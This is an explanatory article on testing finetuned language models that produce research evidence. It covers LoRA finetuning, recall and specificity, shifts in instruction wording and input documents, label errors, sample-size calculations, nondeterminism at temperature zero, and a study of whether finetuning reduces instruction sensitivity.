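# Testing finetuned language models that produce research evidence: robustness to data quality and question wording

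## What finetuned models do in research, and what can change under them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers train it on very large, general collections of text. Finetuning is further training on examples of one task or domain. Researchers in medicine, political science, psychology and other fields finetune language models to decide which papers belong in a review, copy numbers from trial reports, sort texts into categories and estimate how a population would answer a survey. They use the outputs as data for published findings, so these models need testing, as laboratory instruments do, under the conditions in which researchers will use them.

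### How finetuning works

Finetuning trains a model on pairs of an input, such as a news report of an attack, and the output that a person considers correct, such as "kidnapping". The model computes a probability for the correct output, and the training program turns that probability into a loss, usually its negative logarithm, which is close to zero when the probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which to change each weight (an adjustable number inside the model) to lower the loss. It moves all the weights, from about a hundred million to hundreds of billions of them, a small step in those directions and goes on to the next batch of pairs. The starting model is the model before the finetuning under study, even if its developer had already finetuned it for something else, such as following instructions.

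Full finetuning can change every weight and produces a second complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ (d × k) and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The model then computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file that a project has to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) trained adapters amounting to 0.15% of the weights of Llama 3.1 70B on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments.

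LoRA doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. LoRA also did worse when the adapters covered only the model's attention matrices, which is how Hu and colleagues had used it.

Testing depends a good deal on what the finished model takes as input. One common design is a classifier, in which an encoder reads the whole passage and a small layer on top gives a score for each label. It takes no instruction. Its training labels define the question, so the researcher must retrain it to ask a different one. The other design generates text from a prompt, which contains an instruction (the text that tells the model what to do) and the document. Such a model can take a new question without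 retraining, but unlike a classifier, it can also return something that is not a label. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) got unusable answers on 3.3% of posts from a finetuned Qwen2.5-3B, and on 15.1% from the commercial GPT-5.6-luna without finetuning.

### Four uses

In screening, the model sorts papers for a systematic review. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEADS, a Mistral-7B model finetuned for such reviews. LEADS takes a citation and the review's criteria for patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, and outputs yes, partial, uncertain or no for each criterion.

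Data extraction comes after screening. The model takes the full text of a trial report, the definition of a group ("patients who received the drug") and the field wanted ("number of participants"), and outputs a number.

Coding texts means assigning them to categories. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) finetuned ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million weights, on the Global Terrorism Database. The model takes a description of an incident and assigns it one or more of nine attack types, such as bombing or hijacking. It calculates a separate probability for each type and assigns every type with a probability above 0.5.

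The fourth use is predicting how people answer survey questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave models a question and a group, such as people living in the American South. The models predicted what share of the group would choose each answer option, such as "very likely" or "somewhat likely". The correct output is the distribution of answers in a real poll, and training moves the model's shares towards it.

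### Scoring the output

Researchers usually test a finetuned model on held-out data, which are examples that come from the same collection as the training data but were not used in training. They compare the model's outputs with reference labels, which are the answers that people gave.

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the two agree. It can mislead badly when one category is rare. For example, a review might have 1,000 citations to screen, of which 50 belong in it. A model that finds 40 of the 50 and correctly rejects 902 of the other 950 has an accuracy of 94.2%. A model that rejects everything scores 95% but is useless, because it finds none of the 50. Recall, the share of true cases that a model finds, is 80% for the first model and zero for the second. Specificity, the share of non-cases that a model correctly rejects, is 94.9% for the first and 100% for the second. Similarly,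 on real data, Meher's classifier got every label right on 75.5% of incidents but found only 40 of 154 hijackings, a recall of 26%. Some studies report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right.

All of these are estimates from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. The interval runs from about 67% to 89% for 40 found out of 50, and from about 76% to 83% for 400 out of 500. The 950 irrelevant citations don't narrow the interval for recall, because only true cases count towards it.

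### Why researchers still finetune small open models

General models on sale in 2026 can do all four tasks from an instruction alone, but accuracy is still one reason to finetune. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option and needs no training. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had learned from the paper's human labels. On 13 tasks where Jev fell short, LoRA finetuning of Qwen3.8-27B on 500 labels closed a median 97% of the gap to the published method and took about one hour on a single graphics processor. Šuppa and Kopčan picked the papers by hand and leaned towards hard cases, so the proportions hold only for that sample.

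Finetuned models also did better in most other comparisons. On 2,000 incidents, Meher's classifier reached 75.8% accuracy, against 65.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 61.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both given one plain instruction and no examples. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a finetuned Llama-3.2-3B beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all seven of its general datasets for extracting relations from text. However, Claude Sonnet 5 without finetuning beat every finetuned model in Huynh and Pham's test. None of these comparisons includes the strongest general models of December 2026. They support the modest claim that a small finetuned model is often good enough to consider.

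Cost is a weaker argument for finetuning than it used to be. Jev classified 1,000 test items for a median of five cents. Commercial models charge by the length of the text, so full papers cost far more than short posts, and a model on the researcher's own machine carries no such fee. But finetuning needs human labels. Šuppa and Kopčan's search for better questions to put to Jev used between 876 and 1,500 labels for each task, including the validation set. Even at ten cents a label, that comes to roughly $90 or more per task.

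Privacy and permanence are harder to get from a commercial model than from an open one that researchers run themselves. Confidential interviews or posts about mental health need not leave the building if the model runs there, whereas Šuppa and Kopčan note that OpenAI stores monitoring logs of requests to its GPT-6 Luna Decisions model for up to 30 days. Open weights also stay fixed. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise starting with small open models largely because researchers can keep a frozen version, share it, and rerun the analysis on ordinary hardware. Vendors can change a commercial model without notice, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the older version may then be hard to recover. Even without an announced change, 173 of 6,324 labels differed when Šuppa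 and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice.

A finetuned model can be open or closed, though. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested models on coding German survey answers, and a finetuned GPT model performed best, ahead of the open models. A team that chooses the GPT model for its accuracy can't keep a frozen copy of it.

### Three things that can change

A held-out test repeats the conditions of training, with the same instruction, labellers and kind of document. A shift is any difference between the conditions under which researchers trained or validated a model and those under which they use it. Three kinds of shift matter most here, and a model can pass a held-out test yet fail under each of them.

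**Wording of the instruction.** Suppose a researcher finetunes a model on abstracts that each come after the same instruction, "Is this a randomised trial? Answer yes or no." With that instruction, the model classifies 95 of 100 held-out abstracts correctly. When a co-author instead types "Does this abstract report a randomised trial? Reply yes or no.", it classifies 80 correctly. The held-out test could not have revealed this drop because it used only the original wording.

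The numbers are invented, but models that haven't been finetuned for the task show the same effect. Suh and colleagues described the same survey groups to Llama-3-70B in three ways and measured the distance between its predicted answers and the real ones, where zero is a perfect match. A question-and-answer format gave 0.138 and a first-person sentence ("I currently reside in the South") gave 0.143. Telling the model to answer as if it lived there gave 0.209, which is worse than the 0.178 from spreading the answers evenly over the options. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that different words produce different tokens, which shift the probabilities and can flip an item near the boundary between two labels. A classifier that takes no instruction doesn't have this problem. For models that do take instructions, experiments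 are needed to show whether finetuning reduces it.

A held-out test cannot detect a labeling mistake that appears in both the training and test labels. Suppose coders sort posts into "supports the policy" and "opposes it", and they take sarcasm at face value. A model finetuned on thousands of these labels learns to do the same. If ten of the 100 held-out posts are sarcastic, all ten carry the wrong label, and the model scores 100% because it matches every reference label. Against correct labels it would score 90%, and on a forum where half the posts are sarcastic, about 50%.

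Huynh and Pham's data carry this kind of risk because each label is the name of the Reddit forum where the post appeared, so a post in the anxiety forum counts as anxious even if the writer is describing a relative. It can be hard to tell a labeling convention from an error. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan used, annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts promoting hate groups, which the name does not suggest. Jev, taking the name literally, applied the label to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels. Finetuning teaches a model such a convention, which raises its score whether or not the convention suits the research question.

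**The quality or kind of input documents can change.** Suppose most of the anxiety posts in both the training and held-out sets read like "My anxiety is back". The model does well on the held-out posts, but then labels a new post, "I lie awake listing everything that could go wrong", as depression.

Huynh and Pham tested almost exactly this on a corpus in which 69.3% of anxiety posts contain "anxiety" or a variant. They deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and scored each model again. A LoRA-finetuned Qwen2.5-3B fell from an F1 of 0.812 to 0.559 on anxiety, and its recall fell to 42%. GPT-5.6-luna, which had no finetuning on these posts, fell only from 0.806 to 0.720. Huynh and Pham offer finetuning only as a candidate explanation for the dependence on the keyword, and the two models also differ in size and family.

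Documents also change over time. Meher trained on incidents before 2017 and tested on later ones, which is a stricter test than a random split. The database's coders recorded the attack type as unknown for 3.8% of the earlier incidents and 11.5% of the later ones, so the mix of cases had changed considerably. Some models remain about as accurate when the source changes. Suh and colleagues finetuned Llama-3-70B on questions from one American survey organisation, and the distance between the model's answers and the real ones was 0.094 on new topics from that organisation and 0.096 on questions from another.

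### Robust, reliable, valid

Robustness is how little performance changes under a stated shift. A claim of robustness has to name the shift, because a model may perform just as well when someone rewords the instruction but much worse on scanned documents. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same item agree. Validity is how far the output measures what the researcher says it measures. Reliability does not guarantee validity, but Camuffo and colleagues, following the literature on human coding, treat it as a precondition, since a measure that gives a different result each time cannot be tracking anything stable.

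A crude rule that marks a post as anxious if it contains "anxiety", "anxious" or "anxieties" would be perfectly reliable, because it returns the same labels on every run. It would also be perfectly robust to rewording, because it has no instruction to reword. But on Huynh and Pham's corpus its recall would be only 69.3%, and it would also flag every post about somebody else's anxiety. The 30.7% of anxious posts it misses come from people who have not named their condition, and these are the people it is most important for an early-warning study to find.

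That pattern in the errors can matter more than how many there are. Camuffo and colleagues, citing work by Ludwig and others, point out that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias a study's estimates if the errors correlate with a variable under study. A researcher who used the keyword rule to compare newcomers with long-standing forum members might well mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in anxiety.

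## Planning the test: conditions, comparisons and sample size

A test plan starts with the finding that the model's answers will be used to produce, because whether a pattern of errors matters depends on that finding. This section and later ones use an invented example. A team wants to know whether articles share their data more often when the journal has a data policy. It has 40,000 articles, half from journals with a policy and half from journals without one. A small open model, finetuned for the task, reads an instruction and an article and answers yes or no to whether the article shares its data. The team draws 500 articles at random from each group and has people code them. These 1,000 articles are the validation sample, which the team will use to measure and correct the model's errors.

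### From the claim to a list of conditions

The claim is a difference between two percentages. Errors that are more common in one group would distort that difference, so the team needs the model's recall and specificity for each group. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, likewise advises researchers to validate a model separately on any subsets where its performance may differ, such as texts in different languages.

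Next, the team lists what may differ between the test and the real run. Camuffo and colleagues sort the causes of unstable labels into five groups, which work well as a checklist.

| Source of variation | How it changes labels | In the data-sharing case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and coding rules | Where the rules are vague, the model relies on surface features | The rules must settle whether "available on request" counts |
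| Wording and layout of the prompt | Phrasing, order and stray cues shift the probabilities | A co-author rewords the instruction |
| Preferences of the model | Different models lean towards different labels | The team finetunes a newer starting model |
| Reading the label from the output | The collecting program misreads or drops answers | "Yes, on request" enters the data as a yes |
| Computing system and combining of answers | Versions, number formats and hardware differ | The final run moves to another computer |

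Camuffo and colleagues wrote the checklist for general models. A team with a finetuned model should add the training labels and the training run to the checklist, and give more weight to changes in the documents.

The abstract of the same paper reports that minor design choices shifted answers by 12 to 85 percentage points, but both ends of that range come from changes that altered the meaning of the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues gave general models such as GPT-4o the same two business descriptions, A and B, asked which was more likely to succeed, and repeated each version of the question 20 times. The 12-point effect came from asking instead which description was "better written". The 85-point gap is between telling the model to answer as the founder and telling it to answer as an environmental activist. Among rewordings meant to keep the meaning, restructuring the clauses shifted the answers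 by 8 to 28 points relative to the other phrasings, turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5, and synonyms made a difference of 3 points that could be chance.

An irrelevant cue also shifted the answers. Saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business moved them by about 13 points compared with an unknown name. In the data-sharing case, the name of a journal known for its data policy could shift answers in the same way, but in only one of the two groups. Changing the model also had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose A in 15% of its 20 answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it every time. These results justify testing for such shifts, but they rest almost entirely on one pair of texts, so they are a poor guide to how large the shifts will be across thousands of articles or in a finetuned model.

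### Building variants that people have checked

A variant is useful only if the team knows whether the correct answer should change. For an article that offers data on request, "Are the data behind this article available?" and "Does this article share its data?" could have different correct answers, even though the questions look like paraphrases.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) makes small, controlled changes to the documents themselves, including spelling mistakes, capital letters, passive sentences, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. GPT-4o makes each change. A program then counts the single-character edits between the old and new text and discards versions that changed more than expected, so that any difference in the model's answer comes from one feature of the language. For classification tasks, four people check each remaining text in two stages. They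 first judge whether it contains the intended change and still reads fluently, and 70–90% of texts pass this stage for most types of change. They then label the text without seeing the original label, which shows whether the correct answer has changed. Texts with no clear answer are removed, leaving about 100 for each type of change.

The FLUKE score compares each text with its own altered version:

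U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if not, and mᵢ is the same for the altered text. In a set of 100 pairs, if ten texts go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but U is 20. The two kinds of change may fall on different groups of documents, so U is a better warning than accuracy. But U is a rough measure with 100 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval around a U of 10 runs from about 5 to 17.

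Otmakhova and colleagues finetuned three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and compared them with general models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GPT-5. The general models were more robust, though still unstable under many changes. Natural rewording, especially negation, did more harm than flipped letters. The most harmful changes also differed between tasks, so a team cannot assume that a change found harmless in another study will be harmless in its own.

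*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AUGMENT, which produces paraphrases by rule. It used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reword sentences in five ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive, using formal style, and using African American English. Each paraphrase has to follow its rule, keep the meaning and sound like something a real user might write. People judged 4,452 paraphrases on these criteria, and Chataigner and colleagues then built automatic filters to imitate the judgements. Of the paraphrases the filters accepted, people had also accepted 93% for formal style, 67% for synonyms and only 43% for active and passive. Without human checks, the filters would therefore have let through more bad active–passive paraphrases than good ones. When no paraphrase passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence, and these unchanged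 items can make a model look more stable than it is.

The data-sharing team needs only three or four paraphrases of one instruction. Two colleagues can check them all against the coding rules in an hour, so the team doesn't need to rely on a filter. Automatic checks become worthwhile when the team alters hundreds of articles, but people should still label a sample of the altered texts blind, as in FLUKE.

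### What to compare, and on which articles

The 1,000 coded articles must stay out of training and out of every decision about the instruction. Törnberg's rule is to validate only after the prompt is final, because tuning on the validation data makes performance look better than it is. Suppose the team tries ten equally good instructions on 150 true cases and keeps the one with the highest recall. If the true recall is 0.90 and the ten sets of errors are independent, the winner's measured recall will be almost four percentage points too high on average. In practice the errors overlap, so the exaggeration is smaller, but choosing the instruction on a separate development set avoids it altogether.

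Interpreting the finetuned model's scores requires two comparisons. First, the team should run the starting model on the same articles with the same instructions, because only that comparison can show whether finetuning made the labels more or less stable. Second, it should have different coders relabel at least part of the sample without seeing the first labels. Törnberg recommends judging the model's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other. If two trained coders agree on 92% of articles, it makes little sense to require 97% agreement between the model and a coder.

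All these comparisons should be paired, meaning that both models, or both instructions, label the same articles and the team analyses the difference article by article. Some articles are hard for every model, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If A and B are the two models' scores on an article, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

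The covariance is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same articles, and this reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. Suppose the finetuned model is right on 450 of 500 articles and the starting model on 435, a difference of three points. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 7 points, which includes no improvement. Now suppose we also know that the finetuned model alone is right on 25 articles and the starting model alone on 10. Using these counts narrows the interval to roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points without labelling more articles.

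Wang (2025) does a similar calculation for 164 programming problems in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired comparison, or by 8 points in a paired one. If each model also answers every problem many times and the analyst averages the results, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. Yes-or-no labels will gain less from averaging, because they usually change less from run to run than whole programs do.

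Applying four instructions to 500 articles gives 2,000 outputs but only 500 independent articles, so an analysis that treats all 2,000 outputs as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. The data-sharing team can do this with articles by drawing 500 at random with replacement, keeping every output for each one drawn, recomputing the result, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

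### How many articles people must code

Only true cases count towards recall, so the team first works out how many of them it needs. For an expected recall p and a 95% interval of plus or minus d, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 true cases. If 30% of articles share their data, people must code about 460 articles to find that many. The team's 500 articles per group should contain about 150 true cases, and usually between 130 and 170, which keeps the interval close to five points either way.

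By the same calculation, the difference in recall between the two groups has an interval of almost seven points either way, and pairing cannot narrow it because the groups contain different articles. If only 10% of articles in one group share data, 500 articles contain about 50 true cases, and the interval for recall widens to about eight points either way. The team would need to code about 1,390 articles to bring it back to five. Specificity can be estimated more precisely. With 350 non-cases and a specificity of 0.95, the interval is only a little over two points either way.

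Published rules of thumb for sample size can mislead here. Törnberg gives 20 to 30 examples of each category as a practical minimum for basic confidence, but recommends a proper calculation where precision matters. With 25 true cases, a recall of 0.90 has an interval of 12 points either way, far too wide for this claim. Camuffo and colleagues suggest having experts label 5–10% of the collection, which would mean 2,000 to 4,000 articles. But precision depends on how many articles people code and hardly at all on what share of the collection they make up, so a collection of 400,000 articles would need the same 500 per group.

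### The pass mark, the pilot and the full test

The team should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. The mark should follow from the claim, for instance that rewording the instruction changes recall by no more than three points. The model should then pass only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies between −3 and +3 points. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will often miss a real one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes such bounds in advance, and it includes a null test that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the null test finds a difference, there is a fault in the testing method.

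This rule is hard to meet with few true cases. If a new wording changes the answers on only six of 150 true cases, three in each direction, recall stays the same, but the interval is 3.2 points either way and the model fails. With 300 true cases and 12 changes, the interval would be 2.3 points either way and the model would pass. The team could therefore test rewording on both groups together, then check each group for signs of a different pattern.

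A small pilot shows which conditions are worth including in the full test. It should be crossed, meaning the team runs every combination of conditions on the same articles. The team could take 100 articles from outside the validation sample and test them with two models, four instructions, two text formats and two repeats, for 3,200 outputs. People don't have to code these articles first, because the team can count how often a label changes without knowing which label is right.

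The effect of one choice can depend on another, so it helps to test choices in combination. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, crossed seven general models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, with 12 versions of a task, three runs and 3,000 tweets. Presenting tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Testing only one model would have given the wrong direction for three or four of the others.

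For a yes-or-no label, Camuffo and colleagues set a minimum of three paraphrases with ten repeats each on one model, or 30 answers per text. They recommend three to five paraphrases with 20 repeats each on two model families, or 120 to 200 answers per text. For 1,000 articles, that is 30,000 answers at the minimum and 120,000 to 200,000 at the recommended level. They leave the best split between paraphrases, repeats and models to future simulations. Reiter and colleagues found that repeats added almost nothing to the uncertainty in their estimates compared with task design, which suggests using fewer repeats. If the model being tested is finetuned, adding a second family also requires finetuning a second starting model.

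Repeated runs are most useful for finding borderline texts. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a finetuned model classified each of 3,850 segments of police incident logs five times for each of four types of vulnerability. The researchers sampled the model's answers with some randomness so that its labels would vary on segments close to a decision boundary.

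Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, followed much of this order. They piloted their design on 300 texts about protests, then registered the sample, definitions, measures and analysis before the main experiment. They also reported their departures from the plan, including their failure to carry out a registered repeat run on the same computing platform. The data-sharing team should likewise register its plan after the pilot, run the full test once on the 1,000 coded articles, and report every departure.

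### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The program divides the model's raw score for every token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token more strongly. At zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but often they do not.

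Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits of a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch can change the order of the arithmetic. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed affects sampling but not rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, so they are more likely to change an answer thousands of tokens long than a one-word label.

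The measurements fit this account. When Mamaev and colleagues moved two open models to a second computing platform at temperature zero, 0.75% of Gemma 4 31B's labels for four social science concepts changed, as did 1.12% of Qwen 3.6 27B's. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs of a model called M2.7. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports that when gpt-4.1 graded 23 students' homework five times, only 65.2% of the students received the same total every time.

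A model can also choose the same label on every run while the probability it assigns to that label varies. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, its probability for answer A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, so A would have been the most probable answer every time. They report this spread even at temperature zero.

The number format affects how much results vary between hardware set-ups, and researchers can choose the format when they run models on their own machines. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics processor and batch size. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 0.94 points with BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.13 with the 32-bit format FP32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,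 which writes long chains of reasoning, varied by 9.15 points on a harder set in BF16 and not at all in FP32.

Some commercial models don't offer temperature zero. The gpt-5 model in *Beyond Unit Tests* had a minimum temperature of 1 and gave only 13% of students the same total in all five rounds. Claude Sonnet 5, which Mamaev and colleagues ran without temperature control, reproduced 91.8% of 182 labels.

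None of these measurements comes from a finetuned yes-or-no model, so the data-sharing team should run its own model twice and count the labels that change. If 1% change, that is about ten of the 1,000 coded articles and 400 of the 40,000. These changes are small compared with a five-point uncertainty in recall, unless they fall mostly in one group. The team can remove nearly all of them by using FP32 or a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for open models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Even in a repeatable run, the label is doubtful when yes and no are nearly tied, so the team should save the probabilities as well as the labels.

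### What to record, and when to test again

The team should record enough for an outsider to repeat the run. Camuffo and colleagues list the model's name, version and date, the number format, batch size and hardware, the temperature and other decoding settings, and the exact prompts. They also keep the raw outputs and the probability of each label where the model provides it. For a finetuned model, the team should add the exact starting model, the training data and settings, the seed, and the finished weights or adapter. Mamaev and colleagues froze their prompts and published a hash of each, which is a short code, computed from the file, that changes if a single character is altered.

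A change in the model version, decoding settings, number format or hardware should trigger a retest. Camuffo and colleagues recommend retesting on an audit set, a fixed collection of about 100 texts. They suggest 60% typical examples, 30% borderline cases and 10% unusual ones. They also set limits on the change in kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A change of less than 0.05 is acceptable, a change from 0.05 up to 0.10 should be investigated, and work should stop if the change is larger.

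These limits are tight for such a small set. When yes and no are equally common, one extra error in 100 texts lowers kappa by about 0.02, so a net increase of three errors is enough to require an investigation and five are enough to stop the work. With the 30 to 50 texts that Camuffo and colleagues accept as a minimum for simple labels, two or three errors can be enough to stop it. Kappa can also stay the same when errors in opposite directions cancel out. The team will learn more by checking which texts changed labels and comparing the number of changes with the number it found when it ran the same model twice. If the audit set shows a real shift, the team should repeat the full test on the 1,000 coded articles, because the audit set is too small and too deliberately chosen to estimate recall in either group.

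A team can retest a finetuned model only while the model is available. Finetuned versions of OpenAI's models stop working when the company retires the underlying model, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Existing customers can start new finetuning jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A team that relies on such a model should finish its reruns before the model's shutdown date and archive every raw output, because afterward it can neither repeat the run nor finetune the same model again.

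## Rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning

Suppose the data-sharing team finetuned its model with a single instruction, "Does this article share its data? Answer yes or no." If the team uses that exact instruction for all 40,000 articles, rewording cannot affect the run. Testing other wordings is still worthwhile because colleagues will reuse the model with their own instructions. The team also chose its wording more or less arbitrarily, so readers need to know whether an equally good one would have changed the finding.

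### Running the test

The team writes ten or more instructions that have the same correct answer for every article, checks them against the coding rules, and fixes the list before it scores anything. The training instruction stays off the list and gets its own score, because the aim is to measure unfamiliar wordings. The team then runs the model on the 1,000 coded articles once per instruction, changing nothing else, and calculates recall and specificity each time. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of one of those scores across the instructions:

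S = √( Σ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) )

Here K is the number of instructions, Mₖ is the score under instruction k, and M̄ is the average score. The effect of finetuning is the finetuned model's S minus the starting model's S.

Three or four paraphrases are enough to reveal a large drop in scores, but not to estimate their spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation calculated from four values runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten values, it runs from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate.

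Chance also contributes to S, because the model will make slightly different errors under each instruction even if all the instructions are equally good. If d is the share of items on which the model is right under one instruction and wrong under another, and n is the number of items, chance alone produces an S of about √(d / 2n). With 300 true cases and d = 4%, that is 0.8 percentage points of recall. A measured S of one point would therefore be very little evidence that the wording matters.

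The team should publish the score under each instruction as well as S. Suppose recall is between 87% and 91% under nine wordings and 77% under the tenth. S is about four points with the tenth wording and 1.2 without it. Telling users to avoid that wording is more useful than telling them to expect a spread of four points. For each wording, the team should also recompute the gap between journals with and without a data policy, since a wording that adds the same number of wrong yes answers to both groups doesn't change the gap.

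In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced "performance spread", the highest score minus the lowest across many prompt formats. Their work drew attention to the problem because formatting alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tests. The range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow as researchers add more formats, so ranges from studies with different numbers of formats aren't directly comparable.

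Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, objected that accuracy misses much of what rewording does, since a model may give a different wrong answer each time or become less certain of the same answer. Their index uses probabilities instead. For N equivalent prompts x₁ … x_N, where yⱼ is the model's response to xⱼ and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens, it is

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

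averaged over all the prompt sets in a dataset. If the model gives a one-token "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, ψ is |log(0.6 / 0.9)|, or 0.41, although the label is the same both times. Chatterjee and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions did not reliably lower the index. On multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing gave 0.19 for the base version of OLMo-7B and 0.83 for its instruction-following version. Adding a single worked example to the prompt almost always lowered it. The index never consults the correct answer, so it can warn that labels are close to flipping but can't show whether rewording makes them worse.

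### What training on one instruction does

Finetuning on a single instruction could make a model either more or less robust to rewording. The instruction is identical in every training example, so it cannot help the model tell a yes from a no. The model can lower its loss only by learning which features of the documents go with which label, and that knowledge should carry over to other wordings. But nothing in the training penalises the model for relying on the instruction's exact words. If the weight changes take effect mainly when those words are present, the model will use less of what it learned when given a paraphrase.

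In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested the same models before and after finetuning. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights using LoRA on 10,000 query–passage pairs, with three seeds and one fixed instruction per run. A short instruction asked whether the passage answers the query. A detailed one added that only a direct and substantial answer counts and that a passage merely on the same topic does not. GPT-5.5 drafted ten further wordings for the test, and Choi screened them by hand.

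For each test query, the model ranked 100 candidate passages by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant" as its answer. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the top ten results list the best passages first. The table gives the standard deviation of that score across the ten unseen wordings.

| Model | Before finetuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
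|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Before finetuning, the smallest model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording of the instruction. Finetuning cut its instruction sensitivity by 71% with the short instruction and 67% with the detailed one. For the 4B model, the reductions were 57% and 54%. The 95% intervals for all four reductions exclude zero, and average ranking quality also rose.

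At 8B the starting model was already fairly stable. Sensitivity fell by 31% after training on the short instruction and rose by 50% after training on the detailed one, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two finetuned versions was distinguishable from zero, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. This can happen because both changes start from the same measurement of the starting model, and the uncertainty in that measurement cancels when Choi compares the finetuned versions directly. The difference had the same sign in all three seeds, and a third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave almost the same difference when compared with it (0.0106).

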